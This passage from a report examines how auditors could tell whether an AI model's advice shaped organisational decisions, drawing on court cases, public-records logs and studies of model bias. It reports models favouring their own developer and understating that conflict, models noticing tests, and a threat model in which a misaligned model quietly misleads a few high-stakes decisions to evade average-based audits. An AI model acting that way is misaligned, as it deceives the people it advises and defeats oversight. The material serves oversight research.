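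Such a method could show that a lab's memos changed after staff got a new model, but it would provide very little evidence about any one decision. If nearly every document has traces of AI vocabulary, finding them in a particular memo is unsurprising. The traces also reflect the source of the wording rather than the source of the idea. A researcher who has a model polish a memo full of original ideas will leave many traces, while B, who passed on a model's opinion without using AI, will leave none.

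Watermarks give stronger evidence about a single text. In the scheme that Krishna and colleagues tested, software makes the model slightly more likely to choose certain "green" words, and a detector counts them. If a passage has far more green words than chance would produce, it probably came from a model with that watermark. Paraphrasing replaces some of the green words, which is why detection fell so far in their test.

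An ordinary watermark identifies the model that produced a text, but not the conversation it came from. A lab could in principle use a different mark for each chat, which would help trace text that staff copied and pasted. But A's remark at lunch was in A's own words, so it carried no mark. An auditor who wants to know where an idea came from still has to search the logs.

### The cancelled humanities grants

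A US court case shows what chat records can prove when outsiders obtain them. In April 2025 the government cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities, an agency that funds scholarship, museums and archives. Grant holders and scholarly associations sued. The government first gave the court 27 documents as the official record of the decision, none of which mentioned AI. The court ordered it to produce the rest, and it handed over about 3,700 more. In May 2026 the judge found the cancellations unlawful. *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026) describes what those documents and the officials' testimony revealed.

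Justin Fox, an official from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House cost-cutting body, put short project descriptions into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He didn't define DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion) for ChatGPT. Each answer had to start with yes or no and give a brief reason. ACLS, one of the associations that sued, lists an exhibit showing that Fox submitted 1,162 descriptions this way.

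Fox pasted the answers word for word into spreadsheets that DOGE used to select grants for cancellation, which shows that DOGE both saw the answers and used them. The spreadsheets listed each project next to the model's answer, so they were in effect an accidental record of what the decisions were based on. They also let the judge compare similar projects. ChatGPT answered yes for a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans but no for a programme for veterans in West Texas, and yes for the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany.

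Asking the person who nominally made the decision would not have uncovered any of this. The cancellation letters carried the name of the agency's acting chair, Michael McDonald, but he testified that he did not know anyone had used ChatGPT.

The effect of ChatGPT's answers is harder to determine. McMahon found that DOGE cancelled 1,057 grants only because it had classified them as related to DEI, and saw no evidence that Fox or his colleague Nate Cavanaugh had meaningfully reviewed ChatGPT's reasons. Cavanaugh agreed that a grant related to DEI couldn't go on the list of grants to keep, so a yes from ChatGPT was enough to get a grant cancelled.

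But most grants that weren't classified as DEI were cancelled too. DOGE's lists named about 1,477 grants to cancel, and only about 40 grants from the Biden administration survived. Subtracting the 1,057 classified as DEI leaves about 420 that DOGE cancelled without that label. On those figures, about nine in ten of the grants without the label (420 out of 460) were cancelled. This estimate is rough, and the 1,057 may include grants that the agency's own staff had flagged, which Fox simply marked as DEI.

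Other evidence also suggests that the officials would have cut many of these grants without ChatGPT. Fox had already searched the descriptions for words such as "tribal" and "gay", and McDonald described the aim as a "clean slate". When McDonald asked DOGE to spare projects whose stated rationale showed no connection to DEI, Fox and Cavanaugh refused, so ChatGPT's reasons may have been justifications for cuts they already wanted to make.

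The direction of influence is also uncertain. The judge suspected that ChatGPT might have inferred from the officials' repeated requests that they wanted grounds for cancellation, and supplied them. An auditor could test this by giving the same model the same descriptions with a more neutral question and counting how many answers changed. The court didn't need such a test, because it held the government responsible for ChatGPT's classifications once officials had adopted them.

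A lab's records would seldom be this clear. Fox asked the same question more than a thousand times and copied the answers into a spreadsheet, while A asked once and mentioned the answer over lunch. A lab's own auditor could at least get the records without a lawsuit, if the lab had kept them.

### ChatGPT logs from Everett and Bellingham

Journalists at Cascade PBS and the radio station KNKX requested two years of ChatGPT records from nearly a dozen cities in Washington State. They focused on Everett and Bellingham because those cities responded fastest and most fully, according to The Daily Herald's *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work*. Most of the chats they received were for mundane tasks, such as debugging code or summarising meeting notes.

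One staff member in Everett asked ChatGPT to rewrite a letter in the mayor's voice to sound more collaborative and less aggressive. To find out whether the city used ChatGPT's version, an auditor would have to compare it with the letter the city sent. Even an exact match would be evidence only that the city used ChatGPT's wording, not that ChatGPT changed the city's position.

In Bellingham, the journalists could compare the chats with a finished document. KNKX's *Bellingham staffer asked ChatGPT to ‘exclude’ vendor from city contract* (2026) describes how an employee used ChatGPT to prepare the bidding documents for new billing software. The employee asked for requirements that would favour VertexOne over another company, Origin SmartCity. ChatGPT suggested five, and two appeared word for word in the final list. The employee later asked it to tailor another requirement to exclude Origin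 "without explicitly saying so", and that text also went in unchanged. VertexOne won the five-year, $2.7 million contract with a bid about $1 million higher than Origin's.

The journalists had in effect matched logs by hand. At least 16 of the 350 requirements matched ChatGPT's text exactly. ChatGPT may have influenced others, but exact matching misses any that the employee reworded, and KNKX found too little public information to tell.

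The logs show unusually clearly who influenced whom. Before drafting the requirements, the employee had told a colleague that VertexOne was by far everyone's strong preference, so the aim of choosing it clearly came from people. But ChatGPT supplied some of the means. It had pointed out that part of Origin's platform used third-party software, and the employee then asked for a requirement that the product not be built on another platform. An auditor who had to attribute that requirement to either the employee or the AI alone would leave out most of what happened.

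KNKX could not establish how much the AI's wording affected the award, if at all. The selection committee included the employee, and every member gave VertexOne full marks in each category except cost, so it won with 275 points to Origin's 190. But Origin still came second out of 13 bidders despite the requirement meant to exclude it, and the preference for VertexOne predated the requirements. An auditor could check whether the ranking changes when the committee rescores the bids without the 16 matching requirements, though the members' existing preference might affect the new scores too.

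Andrew Hamilton, a lawyer who specialises in procurement fraud, told KNKX that such cases usually come to light through a whistleblower. In this case, the logs were enough because the employee had typed the improper aim into the prompts. The city opened an independent investigation after the journalists asked for comment. Someone at a lab who sincerely asked a model which project to cut wouldn't leave such an admission, and journalists couldn't get a private company's logs through a public-records request.

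## How to tell whether one model's advice shaped many decisions

The Bellingham logs showed ChatGPT's role in a single contract. A lab's auditor would also want to know whether a model had influenced dozens of research and staffing decisions in the same direction, each by too little for anyone to notice. The auditor has to compare groups of decisions or groups of answers to find out, because reading conversations one at a time can't settle the question.

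### What counts as systematic influence

One model's advice has systematic influence when it shifts many decisions in the same direction. Suppose 30 teams at a lab ask the same model which work to drop, and 24 of them cut interpretability. This pattern is consistent with systematic influence but could also arise without it.

If several teams cut interpretability staff after consulting the same model, interpretability might really have been the weakest work. When 30 researchers ask a model why a test keeps crashing and it points them all to the same bug, they all fix that bug, as they would have after asking any competent colleague. The auditor therefore needs to know how often an even-handed adviser would have recommended the cut. Staffing questions, unlike bugs, usually have no right answer to check against, so the auditor has to fall back on what other models or outside experts recommend.

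Shared training data complicates that comparison. Companies train their models on much of the same text, and staff have read some of it too. If that text is full of complaints that interpretability research is slow, every model may give interpretability a low priority, and so may people who never use AI. Replacing the lab's model with a rival's would then change very little, and attributing the pattern to one model would be a mistake.

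The pattern also doesn't show intent. The same 24 teams could cut interpretability whether a developer deliberately trained the model to lean against it, the training data produced that lean by accident, or a misaligned model was pursuing its own aims.

### Curveball

American intelligence on Iraq before the 2003 war is a well-documented case of many claims depending on one source. In the late 1990s, US agencies judged that Iraq could have biological weapons, and in October 2002 they concluded that it did. They changed their judgment partly because of reports of mobile production units, and they relied mainly on an Iraqi defector code-named Curveball for those reports.

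The Bush administration used Curveball's claims in its case for war without a caveat, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*. Someone who read the agencies' estimate and then heard the president warn of at least seven mobile weapons factories might have taken the warning as confirmation. The claim had also become stronger as it was passed on, if Curveball's German handlers are right. Five German intelligence officials said they had told the Americans that Curveball never claimed to have made germ weapons or seen anyone else make them, according to the same paper's *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of ‘Curveball’*.

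President Bush appointed a commission to find out why US intelligence agencies had misjudged Iraq's weapons. It interviewed hundreds of experts and reviewed thousands of documents. The WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) called the agencies "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about those weapons. The commission found that the assessment of Iraq's biological weapons had relied mainly on Curveball, who turned out to be a fabricator. It also found that the military intelligence service handling his reports had never tried to validate them, and that analysts had discounted early signs of trouble.

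The commission could reconstruct this because the agencies had tracked their source, if only by a code name. Investigators could pick out Curveball's claims and ask how much of the case remained without them. Nobody could do the same for a lab's memos if the memos didn't record which ideas came from a model. The agencies had the code name all along, but it would have helped prevent the mistake only if someone had counted the independent sources before the decision.

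The WMD Commission found no indication that the agencies had distorted the evidence. The agencies told the president what they believed. A fabricator's claims therefore had a large influence through sincere people, and a model's slanted advice could have a large influence through A and B in the same way.

The comparison with a lab fails in two ways. Curveball made factual claims that investigators could check after the war, and they found that the defector wasn't in Iraq at some of the times in question. A lab can't check in the same way whether interpretability deserved 20 researchers. A model also gives each person a fresh answer to a different question, so its influence may appear as a bias across many answers instead of one story that everybody repeats. AlgorithmWatch's advice to attribute similar chatbot answers to shared influence is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't measure that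 bias.

### Leans towards a model's own company

A model could have this kind of effect only if its advice favored the same side across many conversations. Researchers have found several such tendencies, but none of the studies below tested a model's advice on which safety project to cut.

Anthropic's remark that its models view Anthropic more positively than rival labs was an anecdote about its models in general. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) later tested the idea in experiments that changed a prompt detail that shouldn't affect the answer and compared the results over many runs. In one test, a user considering investing in an AI company asks how likely the "AI bubble" is to pop within five years. Claude models, including Opus 4.8, gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic. GPT models showed no bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google.

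In the investment test, the company may legitimately affect the answer, because the user wants to know about a particular investment. So the researchers also asked how likely large language models were to lead to human-level AI at any company, and varied only which company a quoted tweet had tagged. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 still favoured Anthropic. In the investment test, Claude often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely admitted that this had affected its estimate.

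In another experiment, closer to a lab's work, Betley and colleagues gave coding agents a file of answers to grade. One model had written all the answers, but the file attributed them to different models. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, gave higher scores to answers labelled Claude Opus 3 than to those labelled GPT-4o. OpenAI's agent, Codex, did the reverse on one of two datasets. An instruction to grade fairly removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex. The researchers warn against using their results to rank companies, partly because they developed most of the tests on Claude models.

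They also give a formula for how many answers must have been biased to produce a shift:

share biased = (rate with the biasing detail − baseline rate) ÷ (1 − baseline rate)

For the adviser who recommends one kind of project 60% of the time instead of 50%, this gives (0.6 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5), or 20%. The overall rate would be the same if one answer in five always favoured that kind of project and the rest favoured it half the time, but nobody could tell from the rate which answers were biased.

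Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, found a similar lean in how models discuss bad news. They preregistered their analysis, then had 21 models discuss 206 negative stories about seven AI companies. On their scale, 0 is even-handed, and 1 means entirely favourable to the model's own company and entirely unfavourable to the others. xAI's models scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. They found no evidence of a lean in models from Google, Meta or Alibaba. The Anthropic models were Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 4.

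At each of the four companies whose models showed a lean, the newest and most capable model leaned least. That may be progress, or newer models may be better at recognising a test. Finke and Casper couldn't tell whether the companies had trained the loyalty in on purpose, whether they had caused it by accident (for example by training on their employees' writing), or whether the models had developed it on their own. They consider it undetectable in normal use, because it shows up only in a large statistical comparison.

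Anthropic's February report also has a finding about self-serving recommendations. For each production model, Anthropic makes a variant that refuses fewer requests, which it uses for safety testing. One such variant, which Anthropic calls Claude Opus 4.6 in the heading and Opus 4.5 in the introduction, showed a mild increase in self-serving bias in settings such as recommending AI systems to users. This led to somewhat misleading statements. But Anthropic says it doesn't generally use these variants for ordinary advice, so the finding is weak evidence about the model that A consulted.

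### Leans that many models share

Laurito and colleagues, in *AI-AI Bias* (2024), found that models prefer text written by a model to text written by a person. They gave five models two descriptions of the same product, research paper or film, one by a person and one by an AI. The models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77% to 95% of the time, depending on the model. Human judges chose GPT-4's descriptions 36% of the time. If a research lead asks a model to compare two proposals, the one an AI drafted may have an unfair advantage.

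The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B, all now old. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) re-analysed the data to test whether each model favoured its own writing most. The estimated extra preference for a model's own writing was 1.9 percentage points, with a margin of error that included zero. The design would almost certainly have detected a preference of 5 points. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and declares this as a competing interest, but anyone can redo the calculations from the public data.

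Studies that Żatuchin reviews suggest that newer models acting as judges sometimes favour their relatives, by about 3 to 12 points. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that models favoured options aligned with themselves about 65% of the time, even after an intervention meant to reduce the bias. Both findings can be right, because favouring an option connected with oneself differs from favouring one's own prose.

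Models also seem to favour AI as a field. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) asked 11 models for ranked advice on investments, courses of study, careers and start-ups. AI appeared in 75% of the lists of five, usually in first place. That could be good advice, but the models also overestimated AI salaries. When the researchers changed only a job's title to a matching AI-related one, the models' salary estimates rose by about 10%, although real salaries for the AI jobs were only 2.7% higher. Compared with official pay data, all 11 models overestimated salaries for AI jobs by more than for similar non-AI jobs.

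*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) concludes that models' preferences for particular sources could completely override the effect of the content, and that simple changes to the prompt often failed to correct this. A model summarising research for a lab might therefore give one institution's papers too much weight.

There is good evidence that models lean, but the size and even the direction of the lean depend on the model version and the task. An auditor therefore can't assume that a lean found in a published study affected the lab's decisions.

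### Comparing decisions with and without AI links

The simplest of four possible tests uses the decision-provenance records directly. The auditor sorts decisions into those with a link to the model and those without, then compares how often each group went in the direction the model supposedly favours. The auditor should choose that direction in advance, because checking 20 possible directions at the usual 5% significance level will produce one false alarm on average even if the model favours none of them.

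The test assumes that the two groups would have turned out alike without the advice, which is often false because staff decide when to ask. Suppose a lab has 400 projects, half of them in trouble, and its managers ignore AI advice completely. They cut 80% of the troubled projects and 20% of the healthy ones, but they consult the model about 150 of the troubled projects and only 50 of the healthy ones. They therefore cut 130 of the 200 projects they asked about (65%) and 70 of the 200 they didn't (35%).

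The auditor would find a 30-point gap that the model's advice did not cause. Comparing troubled projects only with each other would remove the gap, but the auditor would need records of which projects were in trouble before anyone asked the model.

Staff may also choose which model to ask. If managers who already doubt interpretability prefer one model, its users will cut interpretability more often regardless of its advice. An auditor can adjust for a manager's department or seniority, but few records will contain the manager's earlier opinions. The dated notes that Naaman makes before turning to AI would help.

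### How many decisions the test needs

Even if the groups are alike, a small lean takes many decisions to detect. The standard formula for the number needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the share of decisions that match the model's recommendation when people decide without its advice, and p₂ is the share when they have it. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power). For a shift from 50% to 60%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.24) ÷ 0.01, or about 385 decisions per group. With 200 per group, the auditor would miss a real 10-point shift almost half the time.

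Missing links make this harder. Suppose the lab makes 200 AI-informed decisions, of which 120 go the model's way, and 200 others, of which 100 do. The records omit the AI link for 80 of the informed decisions, or 40%, so these end up in the wrong group. What happens to the gap depends on which links are missing:

| Links in the records | Recorded as AI-informed | Recorded as other | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
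| All present | 120 of 200 (60%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | +10 points |
| 40% missing at random | 72 of 120 (60%) | 148 of 280 (53%) | +7 points |
| 40% missing, mostly where staff followed the advice | 60 of 120 (50%) | 160 of 280 (57%) | −7 points |

If the links are missing at random, the gap shrinks to about 7 points and the auditor needs about 750 decisions in each group, roughly twice as many as with complete links. If the groups stay as unequal as 120 and 280, the total needed rises to nearly 1,800, compared with 770 when every link is present. An auditor who knew the coverage, perhaps from log matching, could correct the estimate. Of the 280 decisions recorded as "other", 80 were really AI-informed, so the true gap is 7.1 ÷ (1 − 80/280), or 10 points. The correction removes the bias but doesn't make the estimate more precise.

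The last row is more worrying because it assumes that staff fail to record half the cases in which they followed the model and a quarter of those in which they didn't. This is plausible, since people who put an AI's idea into their own words tend to remember it as theirs, but they may remember arguing with a model. The model would then appear to push decisions in the opposite direction from the true one, and a larger sample would only make the auditor more confident of the wrong answer.

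The formula also treats decisions as independent, but one manager's decisions tend to resemble each other. If each manager makes ten decisions with a correlation of 0.1 between them, the auditor needs 1 + (9 × 0.1) = 1.9 times as many decisions, or about 730 per group. In an example from Żatuchin, treating each of 21,828 choices as independent made the models' preference for their own writing look highly significant, but a test that compared whole models found nothing unusual.

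### Model changes

When a lab moves its staff to a new model, the same people go on making similar decisions. Comparing decisions before and after the change therefore avoids some of the bias from differences in who asks a model for advice and what they ask about. The comparison assumes that nothing else changed at the same time. That is a strong assumption for an AI lab, where a new model may arrive along with a new budget or a new competitor.

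An auditor can relax that assumption if some teams switch later than others. Suppose the share of decisions that go against interpretability rises from 50% to 62% in the teams that switched, and from 50% to 54% in those that haven't yet. The estimated effect of the new model is 12 − 4 = 8 percentage points. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes only that the two sets of teams would have changed by the same amount if neither had switched.

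Economists use the method to study AI in finance. *Generative AI and Asset Management* (2025) reports that hedge funds that adopted generative AI earned annual returns 3–5% higher than funds that didn't, after adjusting for what the funds would normally have earned. But a fund that adopts AI early may also be improving in other ways, so the researchers looked for interruptions that the funds hadn't chosen.

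The before-and-after test also can't detect a bias that the old and new models share. Anthropic describes Opus 4.6 as similar enough to Opus 4.5 in training and capabilities that a dramatic change in alignment was unlikely. A bias in Opus 4.5 could have survived the upgrade for the same reason.

### Outages as natural experiments

Service outages are the kind of interruption those researchers wanted. Investors don't decide when ChatGPT will fail, so a sudden change in their behaviour during an outage is probably due to losing it. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He) compared small investors' trading across five-minute intervals. During outages, their trading volume fell by 5.6% and the number of trades by 6.3%. The result held after excluding days with company news or major economic announcements, and a placebo test found no effect.

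The drop is good evidence that some investors rely on ChatGPT while trading, but by itself it doesn't show which way ChatGPT had influenced their trades. An outage at a lab would have the same limitation, because it would let researchers compare decisions made with the model's advice to decisions made with no advice, but not to decisions made with even-handed advice.

A trader may act within minutes, but a staffing decision at a lab can take weeks, and a manager who loses access to the model for an afternoon can ask the next morning or use another model. If the lab's own model fails, the engineers who fix it may also postpone other decisions, and the auditor could mistake the delay for an effect of losing the advice. Outages are probably useful only for studying quick choices that staff make many times a day, such as which failed experiment to investigate first.

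### Assigning models at random

The most convincing test would assign models to staff at random. One group would use the suspected model, another would use a different one, and the auditor would compare their decisions. Troubled projects and managers who doubt interpretability would then be about equally common in both groups.

Another large advantage of this test is that it doesn't need any links. The auditor knows which model each person had, so staff who forget or conceal its contribution can't put their decisions in the wrong group. But the signal is weaker. If staff consult a model on only half their decisions, a lean that shifts those decisions by 10 points shifts the overall average by 5, and the auditor needs about 1,560 decisions per group.

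The test assumes that people use only the model they receive and that its advice stays within their group. A's lunch with B would break the second assumption if A had the suspected model and B had the other one, because A's remark would pass the model's advice to B's group and make the groups more alike. Assigning models to whole departments would reduce this spread, but a lab has few departments, and decisions within a department resemble each other.

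Staff may also resent being randomly assigned a weaker model. A lab could avoid most of this resentment by randomising the order in which teams get an upgrade. Anthropic says that internal use of a new model usually grows over several days or weeks before the model becomes the widely used default. Randomising the order during that period would cause little disruption, though a few weeks may not produce enough decisions to study. The lab could repeat this with each new model, but pooling the results would measure the effect of upgrades in general instead of the effect of any one model.

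### Replaying the prompts

The four tests need many decisions, but replay needs only the conversation log. An auditor sends the logged prompts to several other models and compares their advice with what staff received. Because every model answers the same prompts, differences in the advice can't come from who asked or which projects were in trouble. The auditor can also repeat each prompt many times to separate a consistent lean from the ordinary variation between answers.

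Suppose the lab has 400 logged prompts about which project to cut. The suspected model ranks interpretability last in 60% of its answers, while three other models do so in about 50%. This is good evidence that the suspected model gives different advice, but not yet that it is biased, since it might be the only one that accounted for the budget correctly. If all four models rank interpretability last in 60% of their answers, they may share a bias or they may all be right.

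An auditor can use the method of Betley and colleagues to check whether a project's name affects how a model ranks it. The auditor keeps the facts about two projects the same, swaps their names and asks the model to rank them again. If "interpretability" comes last whichever description it has, the label is affecting the ranking. This works even when every model has the same bias, because it compares each model with itself.

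A replay also has to reproduce the original conditions. In one of Finke and Casper's experiments, which didn't concern companies, the hidden instructions that the Claude chat service uses often greatly reduced the bias. A replay without them could find a bias that staff never encountered. The lab may also have retired the model version. Models sometimes respond as if they are being tested, too. Finke and Casper found at least 23 responses in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.7 voiced suspicion of a test, mainly about news too recent to be in the model's training data.

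Later messages are harder to replay than first ones. A's second question depended on the model's first answer, so sending it to a different model would continue a conversation that model would not have produced. The cleanest comparison uses only opening prompts, but much of the advice may come later.

Even a perfect replay measures advice rather than outcomes, because people may ignore what they read. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) compared how much people gave to charity after talking to an AI adviser, a human adviser or nobody. The AI gave facts and reasons more often than the human advisers did, but the differences in average donations were small enough to be due to chance (£25.80 with AI advice, £28.30 with human advice and £30.40 with none). The amount people had planned to give beforehand strongly predicted what they gave.

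The study's statistics only weakly favoured the conclusion that the advice had no effect, and the writing assistants in the experiments by Jakesch and colleagues did change people's opinions. But an auditor who finds by replay that a model's advice leans 10 points can't assume that decisions shifted by 10 points. If managers follow the model in three cases out of ten and otherwise decide as they would have anyway, the shift is about 3 points.

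### When a few decisions matter most

An average gives every decision equal weight. A lab might make 400 staffing decisions in a year, of which 399 move one person each and one moves 200 people. The large decision makes up 0.25% of the sample but a third of the moves. The auditor could weight decisions by the number of people moved, but then the result would depend heavily on a single outcome, which could easily be due to chance.

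Release decisions are even rarer. No lab will release 385 models with AI advice and 385 without, so none of the four tests could establish that a model's advice tends to favour release. Yet advice that changed two release decisions in a year could do more harm than a slight bias in hundreds of minor staffing choices.

A misaligned model would have a reason to concentrate on decisions like these. Anthropic considers one pathway to harm in which a model tampers with a few well-chosen experiments, rarely enough for people to overlook it. A model could similarly mislead one manager about a single safety result while ranking projects correctly all year, and it would still pass every test based on averages.

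For the largest decisions, the auditor has to examine each case separately by tracing the documents back to their conversations, replaying the important prompts many times, and asking experts who haven't seen the model's advice to judge the same evidence. If nine out of ten experts would have delayed a release that the model recommended, the lab has a serious reason to investigate the advice, even though a single case can't establish a pattern.

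## What recording costs in time, privacy and candour

Both the statistical tests and the reviews of single large decisions depend on records, which take staff time to make. Suppose each of a lab's 1,000 staff documents five uses of AI a week, at three minutes apiece. That takes 250 hours a week, or about six full-time jobs. Each person spends 15 minutes a week on it, which seems a modest amount of time if the records work.

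The total depends heavily on what counts as a use. Someone who consults a model 20 times a day and documents every use would spend five hours a week on it. If all 1,000 staff did that, recording would take the equivalent of 125 full-time jobs. These figures also leave out checking. If a second person spent two minutes on each of the original 5,000 entries, the weekly total would rise from 250 hours to about 417, or just over ten full-time jobs.

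### Cheaper records and what they miss

A lab could document less, or have software do the work. The assumptions in this table are only illustrative.

| Approach | Work each week | Staff hours | What the auditor loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document every use | 5,000 entries at 3 minutes | 250 | Whatever people forget or conceal |
| Document a random tenth of decisions | 500 entries at 3 minutes | 25 | Links for the other nine-tenths |
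| Capture automatically, with spot checks | 250 checks at 3 minutes | 12.5 | Spoken advice, and what staff made of the AI's output |
| Document only high-stakes decisions | 1 decision at 2 hours | 2 | Advice that nobody recognised as important |

Limiting records to high-stakes decisions saves the most time, but A's question about which projects to cut might not have looked high-stakes when A asked it. By the time the committee voted, the lab would have had to rely on B's memory of the lunch. The lab would also collect only about 50 decisions a year, so an auditor who needs 770 to detect a 10-point lean would wait more than 15 years.

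A random sample of decisions is better for finding patterns, because the auditor can leave out every decision the lab didn't pick, so missing links don't put decisions in the wrong group. But if the lab tells staff in advance which decisions it picked, they may use AI more carefully for those than for others, and if it waits until afterwards, they have to rely on memory.

Automatic capture could store nearly every chat on the lab's own systems, including the prompts an auditor needs to replay them, but not conversations over lunch. Combining it with a written statement for each high-stakes decision would take under 15 hours of staff time a week on these assumptions, so the time required is a weak objection. A more serious objection is that people may behave differently once they know a record exists.

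### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, is an unusually good test case. Its staff had taped meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed the staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, the chairman, Alan Greenspan, revealed that the staff had kept typed transcripts. The Fed quickly agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and members expected it to do the same with future ones. Greenspan had warned that publicity would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

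In *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018), Hansen, McMahon and Prat compared what members said in the four years before and the four years after. They counted words, questions and numbers, and used software to sort the discussion into topics. They also separated two parts of each meeting. In the first, members gave views on the economy that they had prepared over several weeks. In the second, members debated interest rates after Greenspan set out his preferred policy, so they had to improvise more.

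In the rate debate, the average member spoke 30% more words after the change but made 16% fewer statements and asked 29% fewer questions. Members also cited more numbers in both parts. The meetings had become more scripted, with less back-and-forth. But the Fed had also begun lightly editing the transcripts, which might have removed short interjections, and the economy had changed too.

To deal with this, Hansen and colleagues used difference-in-differences, comparing newer members with more experienced ones at the same meetings. Newer members have more of a reputation to build, so publicity should affect them more. The table shows how much more a newcomer's behaviour shifted than that of a colleague with 20 more years at the Fed, as a percentage of the average before the change.

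| Measure | Prepared discussion of the economy | Debate on interest rates |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers cited | +48% | +78% |
| Statements made | No clear difference | −34% |
| Questions asked | No clear difference | −52% |
| Range of topics | Wider | Narrower |

Newcomers seem to have prepared more thoroughly and then held back in the open debate. Judging by the topics they raised, they also became less likely to voice disagreement with Greenspan's proposal. When the researchers tested October 1990 as a false date for the change, they found almost no such differences, so the differences were probably not part of an older trend.

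To find the net effect, Hansen and colleagues measured each member's influence by whether other members, especially influential ones, went on to discuss the same topics. Newcomers' influence rose after the change, including their influence on Greenspan. The researchers concluded that the gain in preparation was at least as large as the loss from conformity, but they did not claim that interest-rate decisions had improved.

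That net judgement is less certain than the two separate effects, because a newcomer who correctly guessed what Greenspan would raise next would score highly without having influenced anyone. In the terms used for AI advice, the score measures apparent uptake but can't show difference-making.

### Did members stop dissenting?

Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, had studied whether the same event made committee members more reluctant to disagree, and found that members voiced less dissent from the chairman after 1993. They only compared dissent before and after the change, so other changes in those years could have contributed. When Hansen and colleagues used the same measure of dissent in their own newcomer comparison, the result was in the same direction but not statistically significant. The evidence that newcomers asked fewer questions is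 stronger than the evidence that they dissented less.

The chair's power may also explain why the committee seemed united. *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (University of Texas at Austin, 2025) describes persistent disagreements among members that seldom become formal dissents, because the chair has so much influence over the final decision. If Greenspan had become more dominant during the 1990s, members might have gone quiet even without the transcripts. But he would probably have dominated the governors most, since they worked in the same building as him. When Hansen and colleagues dropped the other governors and kept the regional bank presidents, their main results became stronger.

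### Would lab staff react in the same way?

Committee members already knew about the tapes, but they changed their behaviour when they learned that their words would be kept and read by outsiders. The study is therefore much better evidence about the effects of retention and publication than about the effects of recording. A record that only an auditor can open might have a milder effect. But staff may worry more about a manager who could read their chats next week than about a historian who could read them in five years.

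A chat with a model also has no chairman to defer to. The comparable loss would be that researchers stop asking whether the director's favourite project is failing, or stop admitting that they don't understand a result. Staff may find a private adviser most useful for these conversations, and if they stop having them, the lab loses the good advice as well as the bad.

The gain in preparation could carry over too. If A had expected to explain why the model's ranking was convincing, A might have checked it before mentioning it to B. A lab could benefit from keeping records even if no auditor read them. But people already face a social penalty for admitting that they used AI, so some may respond by hiding their use instead of checking the output.

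### Moving to unrecorded channels

US financial firms have to keep their employees' business messages. Many bankers and traders still did business over WhatsApp and personal text messages, which their firms couldn't archive. JPMorgan agreed in December 2021 to pay two US regulators a total of $200 million over this. In September 2022, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announced penalties of more than $1.1 billion against another 16 firms. Later cases brought US regulators' total penalties to well over $2 billion.

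The SEC found violations at several levels, including among supervisors and senior executives. A written rule was not enough, even in an industry where everyone knew regulators might ask for the messages. At a lab, a manager who wanted an unrecorded opinion could ask a chatbot through a personal account on a phone.

Lab staff may have less reason than bankers to move work conversations off recorded systems. A banker may use WhatsApp because a client prefers it, but a researcher chatting with an AI doesn't have to suit anyone else. Lab staff can also use strong internal models, sometimes before the public can, so a personal account may give them worse advice. Most would probably stay on the lab's system for ordinary work. But a chat with a personal AI account may leave no copy with any colleague, whereas a WhatsApp message leaves one on the other person's phone.

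Even a little evasion could do disproportionate damage to the record. Suppose staff move only 2% of their chats to personal accounts, but these include half of the chats about whether to delay a release. The lab would still hold 98% of all chats, and an auditor could easily assume that it had nearly all the chats about important decisions. Blocking chatbot websites on office computers wouldn't stop staff from using their phones. Giving them a private way to explore early ideas might work better, but it would deliberately leave some advice out of the record.

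### The fight over OpenAI's chat logs

A lab that keeps a record may have to give it to unintended readers. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had unlawfully used its articles to build AI models. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 26 June, according to Gülen (2025), in *NYT lawsuit forces OpenAI to keep 20M ChatGPT chats*. OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* that the order covered even chats that users had chosen to delete.

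This duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still required OpenAI to hold the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. OpenAI also agreed to keep saving logs from accounts connected with web domains that the news publishers had named.

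The publishers then sought to make OpenAI hand over 20 million consumer chats, which it had randomly sampled from December 2022 to November 2024. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that the sample left out business and education customers. The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats* (2025) reports OpenAI's objection that 99.99% of the chats had nothing to do with the case. OpenAI proposed searching for relevant chats instead.

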